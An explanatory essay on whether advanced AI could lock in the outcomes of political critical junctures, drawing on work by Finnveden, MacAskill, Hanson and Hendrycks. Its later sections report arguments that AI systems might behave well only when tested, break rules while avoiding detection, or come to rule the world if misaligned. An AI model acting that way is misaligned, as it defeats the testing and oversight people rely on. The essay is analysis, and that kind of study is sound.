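# Whether advanced AI makes the outcomes of critical junctures more permanent than those of the past

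## What it means for the outcome of a critical juncture to be permanent

A critical juncture is a fairly short period in which choices that could have gone otherwise settle how a society runs for a long time. Standard examples are revolutions, the founding of new states and the settlements that follow major wars. Political scientists have used the idea since the 1960s, mostly to explain why some countries became democratic and others authoritarian, or some rich and others poor. They have generally assumed that the outcome of a juncture will eventually end. Some writers on artificial intelligence doubt that this will stay true. Past arrangements wore away partly because the people who ran them died, changed their minds or stopped obeying, and AI systems that administer, police and fight might do none of those things. Whether these writers are right depends partly on what counts as permanent,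 a word people use for anything from a few centuries to billions of years.

### Contingency at the time, durability afterwards

In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a chapter of their study of Latin American labour movements, Collier and Collier (1991) defined critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically happen in different ways in different countries and are hypothesized to leave different legacies. A legacy, or outcome, is the arrangement that remains after the juncture: who rules, by what rules and for what ends. Their framework includes the end of the legacy, which they thought "inevitably must occur at some point".

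The sociologist James Mahoney put more weight on choice. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) sets out his three-part account of path dependence. The process is highly sensitive to early events. Those events are contingent, meaning that nothing in the prior conditions explains them. After that, something like inertia keeps the process heading for the same outcome.

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which agents' choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. "Short" means short relative to the process that the juncture sets off, so a decade could be a juncture for something observed a century later but hardly for something observed the following year. "More likely" means more likely than both before and after the period. A juncture therefore need not produce any change. If people seriously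 considered a different path and then restored the old order, the moment was still critical. A juncture also belongs to a particular institution, so a crisis may remake a country's party system without changing its type of regime.

The same article argues that the choices that matter at a critical juncture are mostly those of powerful people. Political science had borrowed a different picture from economics, in which many small accidents tip a system one way. The economist Brian Arthur, for example, imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers drift by chance towards one side of the road. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe, Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794 and Napoleon's conquests then spread it across much of the continent.

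All these definitions combine two facts, that things could have gone otherwise and that the result lasted, though either can be true without the other. Political scientists disagree about how far the first belongs in the definition. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the method, put Mahoney among those who treat contingent choice as a defining feature, while their own volume leaves the degree of contingency for research to establish case by case. There is less room for disagreement about durability. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, wrote, "No legacy, no critical juncture." The argument about AI is almost entirely about durability, which can't be inferred from how open a moment was, even though that openness shows how much depended on the choice.

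Collier and Munck use the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's distinction between self-replicating and constant causes to explain why an outcome lasts. A self-replicating cause keeps reproducing an arrangement after the events that created it are over. For example, a ruling party that controls appointments fills offices with loyal people, who keep the party in control so that it can appoint more of them. A constant cause is a condition that produces the same effect every year regardless of any juncture. Collier and Munck's example is the isolated mine or oilfield, whose workers in Latin America were prone to strike regardless of what deal the state had once made with the unions. Only self-replication makes the result a legacy of the juncture, and most claims about AI and permanence are that AI would make self-replication far more reliable.

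### The Soviet order, 1917 to 1991

The Soviet order was a contingent outcome that lasted for decades and then ended. The Russian monarchy collapsed in early 1917, and for eight months a Provisional Government shared power uneasily with the soviets, elected councils of workers and soldiers. A parliamentary republic, a coalition of socialist parties and a military dictatorship all looked possible. The Bolsheviks were a minority party whose leaders disagreed about seizing power. In October their Central Committee voted ten to two for Lenin's proposal of an armed rising. The rising succeeded, but the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the Constituent Assembly election a few weeks later. In January 1918 they shut the assembly down after a single sitting.

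One can believe both that war and hunger had doomed the monarchy and that Bolshevik rule depended on a few decisions. Capoccia and Kelemen would insist that the monarchy and Bolshevik rule are different units of analysis.

What came next looks much like Mahoney's inertia. The party won a civil war, banned its rivals and had its committees decide who could hold any important post. This system survived Lenin's death in 1924, the German invasion of 1941 and Stalin's death in 1953. But the purposes it served changed. Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, and under Brezhnev officials' job security mattered more than world revolution.

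Three elderly general secretaries then died in under two and a half years, and in March 1985 the Politburo, the party's top committee, chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev wanted to repair the system. He loosened censorship, allowed contested elections in 1989 and gave up the party's legal monopoly of power in 1990. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, but the forces they had counted on did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

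Anyone who claims that an outcome is or isn't permanent has to specify which feature of it they mean. Bolshevik rule, for example, lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, but other results of the Russian Revolution and its aftermath outlasted it. The lines between the Soviet republics became international borders, and much of the security police continued under new names.

### What wears outcomes down

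Several processes weakened the Soviet order, and they recur in most accounts of how settled arrangements come apart.

Rulers die, and their successors rarely want exactly the same things. Stalin's successors began to reverse some of his policies within weeks of his death.

The people around a ruler change even while the ruler lives. People from outside the governing group gradually replace those inside it and bring different interests and experiences, a process sociologists call the circulation of elites. Many of the reformers around Gorbachev, for example, had come of age politically during Khrushchev's thaw.

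The aims an organisation actually pursues can also drift a little every year, often without anyone deciding to change them, while it keeps its name, its founding texts and much of its staff.

Governments have also depended on people's cooperation. They lose much of their power when soldiers refuse to fire, clerks refuse to process paperwork or workers refuse to turn up, as the plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup found. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation.

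Finally, an outcome can end because of rivals or shocks from outside, such as wars, epidemics, slumps and new technologies that favour someone else. The Soviet Union was paying for an arms race when the price of oil, its main export, roughly halved in 1986.

These causes affect one another. Chernenko's death in 1985 mattered because the circulation of elites had produced a reformer to promote, and the reforms mattered in 1991 because they had changed what soldiers and officers were willing to do. So showing that AI would remove one cause, such as the death of rulers, doesn't show that outcomes would become permanent. How much longer they would last depends on the hazard rate from the remaining causes, which is the chance per year that those causes end an arrangement.

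### Lock-in and near-absorbing states

Writers on AI usually use "lock-in" for an outcome that has stopped eroding. *What is lock in* compares definitions, including one from Stafforini and Vandermerwe that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Probability theory has a stricter notion, the absorbing state, which a process never leaves once it has entered. Death is the textbook example, since a person can move between health and sickness many times but cannot return from death.

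No political arrangement is absorbing in that sense. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a single power that dominated Earth's civilisation for ages would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so the question is not whether its dominance would last forever. The general point does not depend on his views about aliens. A political arrangement could realistically be at most near-absorbing, meaning that a society has only a very small probability of leaving it.

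How long an outcome lasts depends heavily on how small its chance of failure is at each step. Collier and Munck, drawing on work by Stanley Lieberson and Thad Dunning, note that a legacy consists of a series of self-replicating steps, and that even when each step is quite likely to succeed, the chance that all of them do falls quickly. If an arrangement has a 95 per cent chance of passing intact from one generation to the next, its chance of surviving twenty generations is about 36 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per generation, the chance is 98 per cent over twenty generations but only about 37 per cent over a thousand. An order could be much more durable than any in history and still be far from permanent on the scale of billions of years that Holden Karnofsky discusses in *Weak point in “most important century”*. In that piece, he counts the idea of lock-in among the weakest parts of his own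 case for the importance of this century.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward for other reasons. It suggests that escape is impossible, but in some of the most worrying cases rulers could change course at any time and never do. A society might also be stuck in a pattern of constant change, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. Political scientists have described something similar in Argentina. Guillermo O'Donnell called the country's politics from the 1950s to the 1970s an "impossible game", and Collier and Munck treat the chronic instability of those years as a stable legacy of Peronism.

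MacAskill therefore prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature becomes locked in when much of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run disappears. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its government might change beyond recognition over the following millennia, but the event could still count as lock-in because it had narrowed the range of possible long-run outcomes. Evidence that a choice will have permanent effects therefore doesn't show that the order it created will survive. To ask whether the outcomes of junctures will still erode, it is more useful to call an outcome locked in when it has become very unlikely to change for a very long time.

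Permanence can be good or bad. A constitution that forbids slavery and protects free speech could be as hard to dislodge as a dictatorship, and most people would be glad of it. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill speculates that the American founders may turn out to have locked in their liberal values, if the ones they wrote down 250 years ago end up in institutions that AI systems enforce. He also sees why decent people might want to lock things in, since leaving the future open means leaving it open to fascists. But if moral views improve partly because new generations replace old ones, a society that locks in even attractive norms also locks in whatever it has got wrong.

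### Three separate claims

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that outcomes settled in the age of advanced AI would last longer than past ones, that someone could make them last almost indefinitely, and that they probably will last that long.

The most modest of these claims is that outcomes would last longer than past ones did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, supports it by arguing that a regime can never be sure of its human supporters' loyalty but could much more easily secure permanent loyalty from AI ones. If that is right, regimes might last for centuries instead of decades, but still fall. The claim could also be false for typical regimes while near-permanence remained possible. For example, fast technological change might topple most governments sooner than before but leave a few that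 nobody could topple.

The claim that someone could make an outcome last almost indefinitely is about feasibility, so it would be true if a method existed, even if no one ever used it. Even if every past order decayed, that is weak evidence against the claim, because past rulers did not have such a method. To refute it, one would have to show that the technology cannot remove every cause of decay.

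Claiming that near-permanence is likely also means predicting what people will do. Someone has to gain enough power, want to keep things fixed and succeed before rivals intervene. MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that events within our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects, and he expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how much possible futures differ in worth) to shrink by about a third this century. But these judgements are about path dependence in the loose sense, and they could be true even if no particular regime or constitution survived.

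nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives a number for something closer to a political outcome: about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure mixes gut estimates with a simple model built on further gut estimates. It also assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second assumption grants in advance much of what is in dispute about drift and disobedience, so the figure cannot help to settle whether such control would last.

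## The case that AI could make an outcome last almost indefinitely

The fullest argument that such control could last is *AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), which the research organisation Forethought republished in 2023. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen aim for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument does not depend on superintelligence. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky had called his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and could point only to informal notes by Riedel, a physicist. The 2022 paper supplied much of the missing detail.

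### The problem of succession

The worry predates the current AI boom. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asked whether twentieth-century totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. The danger was limited if they were short-lived by nature, but if luck had ended them, later tyrants could learn from their predecessors' mistakes and stay in power indefinitely.

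Caplan thought a regime's lifespan depended mostly on succession. A regime can last if each leader hands over to someone equally committed, but a regime with freer neighbours has trouble producing such people. It must either expose its future leaders to the outside world, which weakens their commitment, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma. In *What the Future Holds*, an Econlib post about the chapter, he concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helped solve the problem of succession and political movement towards world government, which would leave a regime with no neighbours to fall behind.

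Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also quotes his estimates for particular futures. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would lower the probability to 3 per cent if people kept their reproductive freedom, and raise it to 10 per cent if governments regulated the technology extensively. If the number of independent countries did not fall, the probability would be 0.1 per cent, and if it fell to one, 25 per cent. His estimate therefore depends much more on the number of countries than on how screening is regulated. Caplan admitted that his estimates involved guesswork, and in a post on Econlib (2008) he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk.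 But he warned that overblown fears of other catastrophes could be used to justify a world government.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes coming to take seriously the idea that humanity is approaching "a critical juncture in the human story". He presents AI as the solution to the problem of succession. Software can be copied exactly, so an AGI could outlive every machine it runs on. Rulers could build AGI agents whose goals closely match their own, write goals directly into a system, or copy their own minds into computers. If one value system then took over the world, perhaps by conquest, no rival would remain to replace it.

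Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and computer programs can outlive people, but their values often change. Finnveden and colleagues rely on more than immortality. Much of their paper is about how an institution could detect and reverse changes in the goals of its own AI systems.

### From stored values to a lasting institution

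Their argument needs four premises:

1. People could store a detailed set of values without losing any of it over time.
2. People could build AI systems that pursue those values and go on pursuing them as they learn.
3. Such systems could do all the work that an institution needs to survive.
4. An institution with this staff, and with unrivalled military and economic power, could stop anyone on Earth from displacing it.

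Storage is the easiest of these to accept. Writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AGI could spend a long time learning a set of values from the people who hold them, including how they would settle borderline cases. The institution could then store the AGI's whole mind, using many copies and error-correcting codes to protect the data.

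Building systems that pursue the stored values is harder. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its designers intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. They suspect people could solve it with enough time and effort. Human officials always want other things as well, such as status or survival, but designers could build AI systems without those desires. Developers could also put an AI system through simulated crises, and might learn to read its intentions from its internal computations.

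The problem is also easier for someone who only wants lock-in. Human-level systems would be enough. Their values would only need to be close to the founders', so a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction could get some borderline cases wrong and still work. An institution without competitors could also use very slow and expensive methods.

An aligned system's goals might still shift occasionally as it learns, because they may be spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving less power to systems that have been running and learning for a long time. The institution would often return systems to a tested state. For jobs that need long experience, such as engineering, copies that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each new design.

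With such systems, an institution could automate its army, police, power supply and administration. Aligned AI systems would not launch a coup or let one succeed. Opponents could no longer hurt the institution by refusing to work for it, so they would have to attack it.

An institution that already dominated the world could watch for such attacks. As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine a separate human-level AI system observing each person all the time. In 2022, hardware that probably had at least the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall. Much less surveillance might be enough if it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or escaping into space. Nuclear power or stored energy could sustain the institution through the dark years after a large asteroid impact. Finnveden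 and colleagues are less sure about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is very centralised. They also make exceptions for alien civilisations and for the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

### Consulting stored minds

An institution with perfectly preserved values would still face unclear cases. Its founders may have told it to preserve democracy, for example, without saying whether digital minds should vote. Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping one or more minds in storage as judges. A judge could be an AI system or an emulation of a founder's brain, meaning a copy detailed enough to run on a computer. For each unclear case, the institution would run a fresh copy of a stored mind, brief it and ask for a ruling. That copy would not have lived through the intervening centuries, so they could not have changed its values. In his 2025 essay for Forethought,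 MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the American constitution.

After a thousand years the judge would have a great deal to learn, and whoever selected the facts could sway the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies, briefing them differently and having them compare conclusions, with some copies advising on how to brief the others. If the ruling changed with the order of the arguments, it would depend on something other than the founders' values. The institution could also summarise a well-informed copy's view for a less-informed copy, and that copy could object if the view broke a rule it had never wanted broken. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future.

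The institution's other AI systems would need to have the goal of following the judges' rulings, and could ask the judges when unsure. They would not each need a full understanding of the founders' values. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be easier to verify that every system had this goal than that every system shared a complicated set of values. Relying on the judges would also create a single point of failure, unless the institution kept several judges and settled their disagreements first.

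These procedures would preserve the judge more reliably than the order the judge once approved. A faithful copy of a founder might look at a transformed world and rule that the old constitution no longer serves its purpose, as the living founder might have done. Finnveden and colleagues accept that whether a change counts as drift or as a sensible response to new facts depends on the original goal. An institution unwilling to risk such a ruling could forbid the philosophical inquiry and technological change that raise new questions. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years because it could stagnate if necessary.

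### Technical premises that lean on a political one

Exact storage and lasting loyalty are technical matters. Staffing is partly political, since rulers have to choose to hand offices and weapons over to machines. Dominance is mostly political, and Finnveden and colleagues assume it, asking what would follow if most of the world's leading powers chose to create such an institution and armed it well enough to protect itself.

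They consider the storage and defence parts of their case solid, but are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

The technical premises depend on the political one more than this suggests. The institution can safely use slow, resource-intensive alignment methods only if no rival is using faster ones, and it can safely halt technological development only if nobody else is advancing. To monitor other AI systems, it might have to ban any more capable than its own. A government with serious rivals would have to give up some of these protections or risk defeat, so progress in alignment alone wouldn't show that it could make its order last.

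Finnveden and colleagues also think a failure to solve alignment would more likely leave misaligned AI systems ruling the world than bring back the old pattern of rise and decay. AI rule might last, but the winners of a political struggle would not have chosen it and could not use it to preserve their own order.

### MacAskill's additions

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill restates the argument as a series of steps. A dominant power writes a constitution, builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, makes all military and police systems obey the constitution, and reloads the original AGI to check on its successors. He also describes several other ways an outcome could last.

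Rulers might not die. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also be able to choose the values of their successors, both AI systems and, with enough biological knowledge, their own children.

A lasting tyranny would look different if its ruler could design its subjects. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan traced mass terror to rulers' attempts to remake people who did not want to change. MacAskill points out that a ruler whose subjects were designed to approve of the regime would not need to watch or coerce them. A society's morals could also become permanent without a dictator, if each generation designed the next to share its views. Living people might even alter themselves in a similar way, for example if a zealot chose to become incapable of doubt.

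MacAskill also considers how an outcome could last without a single dominant power. Two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforce, provided each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that no one could conquer anyone else, which would freeze the existing division of power. He thinks this might be true of star systems, whose first owners could then keep them indefinitely, though he notes that on Earth such advantages have so far been temporary.

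An order also does not have to be secure from the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can expect to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each. Ten periods cover 10,230 years, and the leaders would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. If they faced the same 10 per cent risk every decade instead, their chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. Even with doubling periods, their chance of survival keeps falling towards zero unless the risk in each period also shrinks. MacAskill gives reasons to expect rulers' means of control to improve, but his example assumes that they improve fast enough.

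### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues say that their claims are mostly about feasibility. 80,000 Hours attempts a forecast by multiplying three rough guesses for the next century or so: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt works. The result is about 0.3 per cent. If Finnveden and colleagues proved that entrenchment will be possible this century, the result would rise only to 1.25 per cent. Changing the guess about success could raise it more. 80,000 Hours set that guess low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and raising it from 5 to 50 per cent would raise the original result to about 3 per cent.

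MacAskill expects more concentration of power than those guesses imply. If AI research speeds itself up, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. Leaders would have reason to build surveillance systems anyway, to guard against new biological weapons, and longer lives would give them a selfish reason to hold on to power. Finnveden and colleagues add that change could become so fast that people who wanted only to be safe in their own lifetimes would build most of the systems needed to keep society stable. Keeping it stable for much longer might then take few additional resources.

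MacAskill cites religious and political purges to show that people would try to entrench their values. His examples are better evidence that rulers try than that they succeed. Catharism, a dissident Christian movement, disappeared from Europe after the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229. But in sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later.

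In 2026 MacAskill put more weight on what people should lock in. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February, he recommended aiming for "viatopia", his word for a state from which society can steer itself towards something good. He compared this to the American constitutional convention, which locked in a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. He also preferred that a coalition of democracies build superintelligence rather than a single country, because any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian but they probably would not all do so. These proposals still rest on the assumption that early choices could have very lasting effects, and they are meant to stop any one ruler from making those choices alone.

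People might also have good reasons to bind themselves early. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought, 2026), finm argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, as with insuring a house before lightning strikes it. Similarly, two rival powers might agree to share the gains while neither knows which will end up ahead, and they would want an agreement that the eventual winner could not break.

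Governments might also acquire the means to entrench their power but not use them. In a November 2026 podcast announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, the researcher Avi Parrack discussed whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, given that SpaceX could provide it with around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. Parrack expects the country to build the capability to dominate space but refrain from using it.

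Later governments would have to show the same restraint. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. With a chance of one in a thousand per year, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. But the yearly chance need not stay fixed, and a society that kept power widely spread might be able to reduce it.

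## The case that outcomes will keep eroding

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that immortal software would create a stable society. He describes two ways values might stop changing. A power with fixed values might take over the world and suppress all others, or many groups might compete for so long that the values best at spreading become the common ones. He argues that immortality doesn't fix values, and that it doesn't bring about a takeover either, since it is easy to imagine a world of immortals who compete with one another.

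If that competition continues, it could erode the outcomes of critical junctures long before values settle. Rivals would still determine how much of a constitution survived, whatever its founders wrote into it.

### Selection with rivals, drift without them

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes what such a world might look like. An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, which its owners can copy at will and run at different speeds. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so copies compete for work until wages barely cover the cost of their hardware, and less productive firms and customs disappear faster than they do now.

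In Hanson's scenario, emulated human brains ("ems") need not die, but one group still replaces another. He thinks that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so within a few centuries of experienced time an em can no longer compete with younger ems and has to retire. Politics also stays unsettled, because shifting coalitions of clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, may dominate firms and cities.

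In the same book, Hanson also gives reasons to expect entrenchment. Strong central rulers become more feasible because leaders can run faster than their subjects and fill trusted posts with short-lived copies of themselves. In the chapter *Variations*, he expects the top few clans to slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. He also assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, and AI systems need not age as human minds do. But if complex adaptive systems in general become inflexible, AI systems with a different design would too.

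Removing the rivals might not keep values fixed either. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which Hanson argued that selection between cultures does more to keep them well adapted than selection within them. Over the past couple of centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war now put less pressure on those that remain. Their norms keep changing, but harmful changes are less likely to be weeded out, a process he calls cultural drift.

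A world government would be the extreme case, with a single culture and no rivals. Caplan feared such a government because it would have no rivals to fall behind. If Hanson is right, the lack of rivals would also let its values drift. Both could be true, since a ruling group might keep power for a very long time while the purposes it served changed beyond recognition.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that AI might end cultural drift, because people may let capitalism run the world of AI systems more freely than they let it run their own. Competition could then select AI cultures strongly enough to stop the drift. But the values that survived would be the ones that helped AI systems compete, whatever the founders had wanted. Laws that required AI systems to follow human culture would prevent this selection, but AI systems would then presumably drift along with human culture.

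Hanson's argument means that a world order without rivals could not rely on the absence of pressure alone to keep its values in place. The stored judges and regular resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose would have to replace selection with deliberate correction, and Hanson's argument doesn't show that this is impossible.

### Selection among AI systems

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has described a related danger, the erosion of values through competition. Competitors repeatedly have to choose between acting on their values and gaining the wealth and power they need to keep up. A government that respects privacy, for example, might gain wealth and power more slowly than rivals that record everything. It can then protect privacy less or lose influence to governments that never cared about it. Either way, privacy becomes rarer, even if nobody has come to value it less.

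Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. Web browsers meet all three, and Hendrycks uses them to show that a dominant position may not last. Microsoft's monopoly gave Internet Explorer a large advantage, but users found the browser slow and unsafe and left it. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and moved to a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. The company survived by giving up its own design, and a ruling group might similarly survive by giving up its founding aims.

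Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to be fast. Several generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime, so the original designers' intentions would soon stop mattering. He also expects selection to favour unscrupulous systems. An AI agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so companies that use the second kind will tend to win. Governments face similar pressure in war. In Hendrycks's example, leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but a 100 per cent chance of defeat without them, might reasonably take the risk.

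He thinks that giving every AI system the right goal would not solve the problem. A goal can change as one system delegates parts of it to others, just as government departments acquire purposes of their own. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture was campaigning for Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Even agents with identical goals can produce a result that none of them wants. The economist Thomas Schelling showed with a simple model that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even when every resident wants some diversity. An order run by perfectly loyal AI systems could therefore still move away from its founders' plans, even if no individual system drifted or joined a faction.

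Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection among AI systems depends on how varied the systems are, how fast they adapt and how fiercely their owners compete. He also thinks that unprecedented coordination between companies and between countries could remove the competitive pressure. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would remove it by force, and would then decide, in place of the market, which systems multiplied. They note that error correction would almost eliminate the copying errors on which biological evolution depends, and that resets would remove much of the remaining variation.

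Even so, some selection would continue, because the systems that passed the institution's tests would be the ones that multiplied. Hendrycks notes that Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests. AI systems could similarly spread by appearing loyal when tested. To last, an institution would have to keep testing for loyalty in ways that its systems could not recognise.

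Finnveden and colleagues also question whether competition would keep favouring particular values. People often need to believe in a cause to fight well for it, and monarchies may have lasted longer when their subjects held religious beliefs that justified the king's rule. But an aligned AI system could share its owner's goal, however odd, and still pursue money or military power as skilfully as any other. A state devoted to building temples could then compete as well as one devoted to conquest, if it put off most of the building until it was safe.

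This works for aims that can wait, but it works badly for limits on conduct, such as respect for privacy or a refusal to threaten civilians, because these restrict what a state's AI systems may do during the competition. So competition might leave a regime's ultimate goals intact and still destroy many of the rules by which it governs.

Selection could also end in a kind of permanence, in which human constitutions erode but the competitive order that replaces them might last. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, describes a future of "predictable competitive dynamics" in which the most ambitious, hardworking and aggressive digital beings fill most of the galaxy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, includes the possibility that AI systems expand their influence in ways that people cannot reverse.

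### The argument from speed

Another reason to expect erosion is that AI systems could think much faster than people. Hanson expects a typical em, or emulated human brain, to run at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, a calendar century would contain a hundred thousand years of experience, about twenty times the length of recorded history. If upheavals sped up as much as thought, an order as durable as Bolshevik rule, which lasted 74 years, would last 27 days. An order would need a chance of collapse of no more than about 1 in 144,000 per experienced year to have a 50% chance of surviving one calendar century.

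Caplan applied this reasoning to violence in an Econlib (2016) post about Hanson's book. He wrote that a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation means a very high risk in each human generation. If ems run at a thousand times human speed, a thousand em generations fit into one human generation. With a 1 per cent risk in each em generation, the chance of peace throughout is about 1 in 23,000. Caplan expected the risk to rise as ems came to see themselves as a separate people. But he made this argument only about AI with human-like psychology, and thought people would stay in charge of more robot-like AI.

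Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two. He told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that something else may happen after that, but he does not know what. He bases his estimate on a comparison of the foraging, farming and industrial eras, in which the economy grew faster each time, and not on the speed of thought.

Hanson argues that faster minds by themselves should not much increase economic growth. He expects the em economy to double every few weeks mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. If it doubled every month for two years, it would complete 24 doublings, which would take the world economy nearly five centuries at its recent pace of roughly one every twenty years. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience the same two years as two thousand. The em era could therefore contain about five centuries'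 worth of political upheaval if upheaval keeps pace with economic growth, or twenty if it keeps pace with the time ems experience.

Some threats to an outcome would probably speed up more than others. Conspirators could plan a coup, and philosophers could lose faith in an official doctrine, as fast as they can think. An army would still have to wait for factories and transport, and asteroids would arrive no more often than before. Defenders would also speed up. A police force of fast AI systems might uncover plots as quickly as conspirators form them, so the number of plots per year matters less than the share that succeed.

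Fast thinking would also shorten the wait for a stable state. Karnofsky notes that digital people could experience a lot of time by the end of this century. If the yearly chance of entering a stable state applied to experienced years, a society running a thousand times faster than humans would face a thousand years' worth of that chance in one calendar year. Speed could therefore end many ordinary regimes in quick succession and also bring a stable one sooner.

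### How new technology has undone old elites

Regimes have often fallen because an invention made someone else richer or stronger. Technology can also change values, and Finnveden and colleagues give agriculture as an early example. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchical societies, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Later, the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

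Elites are vulnerable when their power rests on an asset that an invention can devalue. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603, largely closed the country to foreigners and left military power with the samurai, a hereditary class of warriors. Finnveden and colleagues note that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its isolation. In 1853 a better-armed American fleet that included steam warships arrived, and the government began to rearm. The shogunate fell in 1868, after more than two and a half centuries in power. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, and three years later it ended the samurai's stipends and banned most of them from wearing swords.

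New technology can also weaken an elite when no fleet is involved. Railways and steamships brought cheap North American grain to Britain, where wheat prices fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Rents on much farmland fell too. In 1911 the House of Lords, which landowners had long dominated, lost its veto over most legislation. Cheap grain was one of several causes, but it weakened the landowners while industry and finance were enriching other people.

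If AI speeds up invention, such shifts could come every few years or months. A government might control today's best chips, but a new kind of computer might not need them. A surveillance system might fail against a new method of encryption. Each invention gives outsiders a chance to acquire something rulers do not control.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that this matters only when the competing groups start out roughly equal. A coalition that already dominated the world, and could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked, could adopt each invention itself. A government might replace its chips and keep its constitution, unlike the samurai, who could not all become conscripts and remain samurai. This reply seems right for a coalition with a very large lead, but it is much weaker for one of several comparable powers, or for rulers who depend on the loyalty of whoever makes the discovery.

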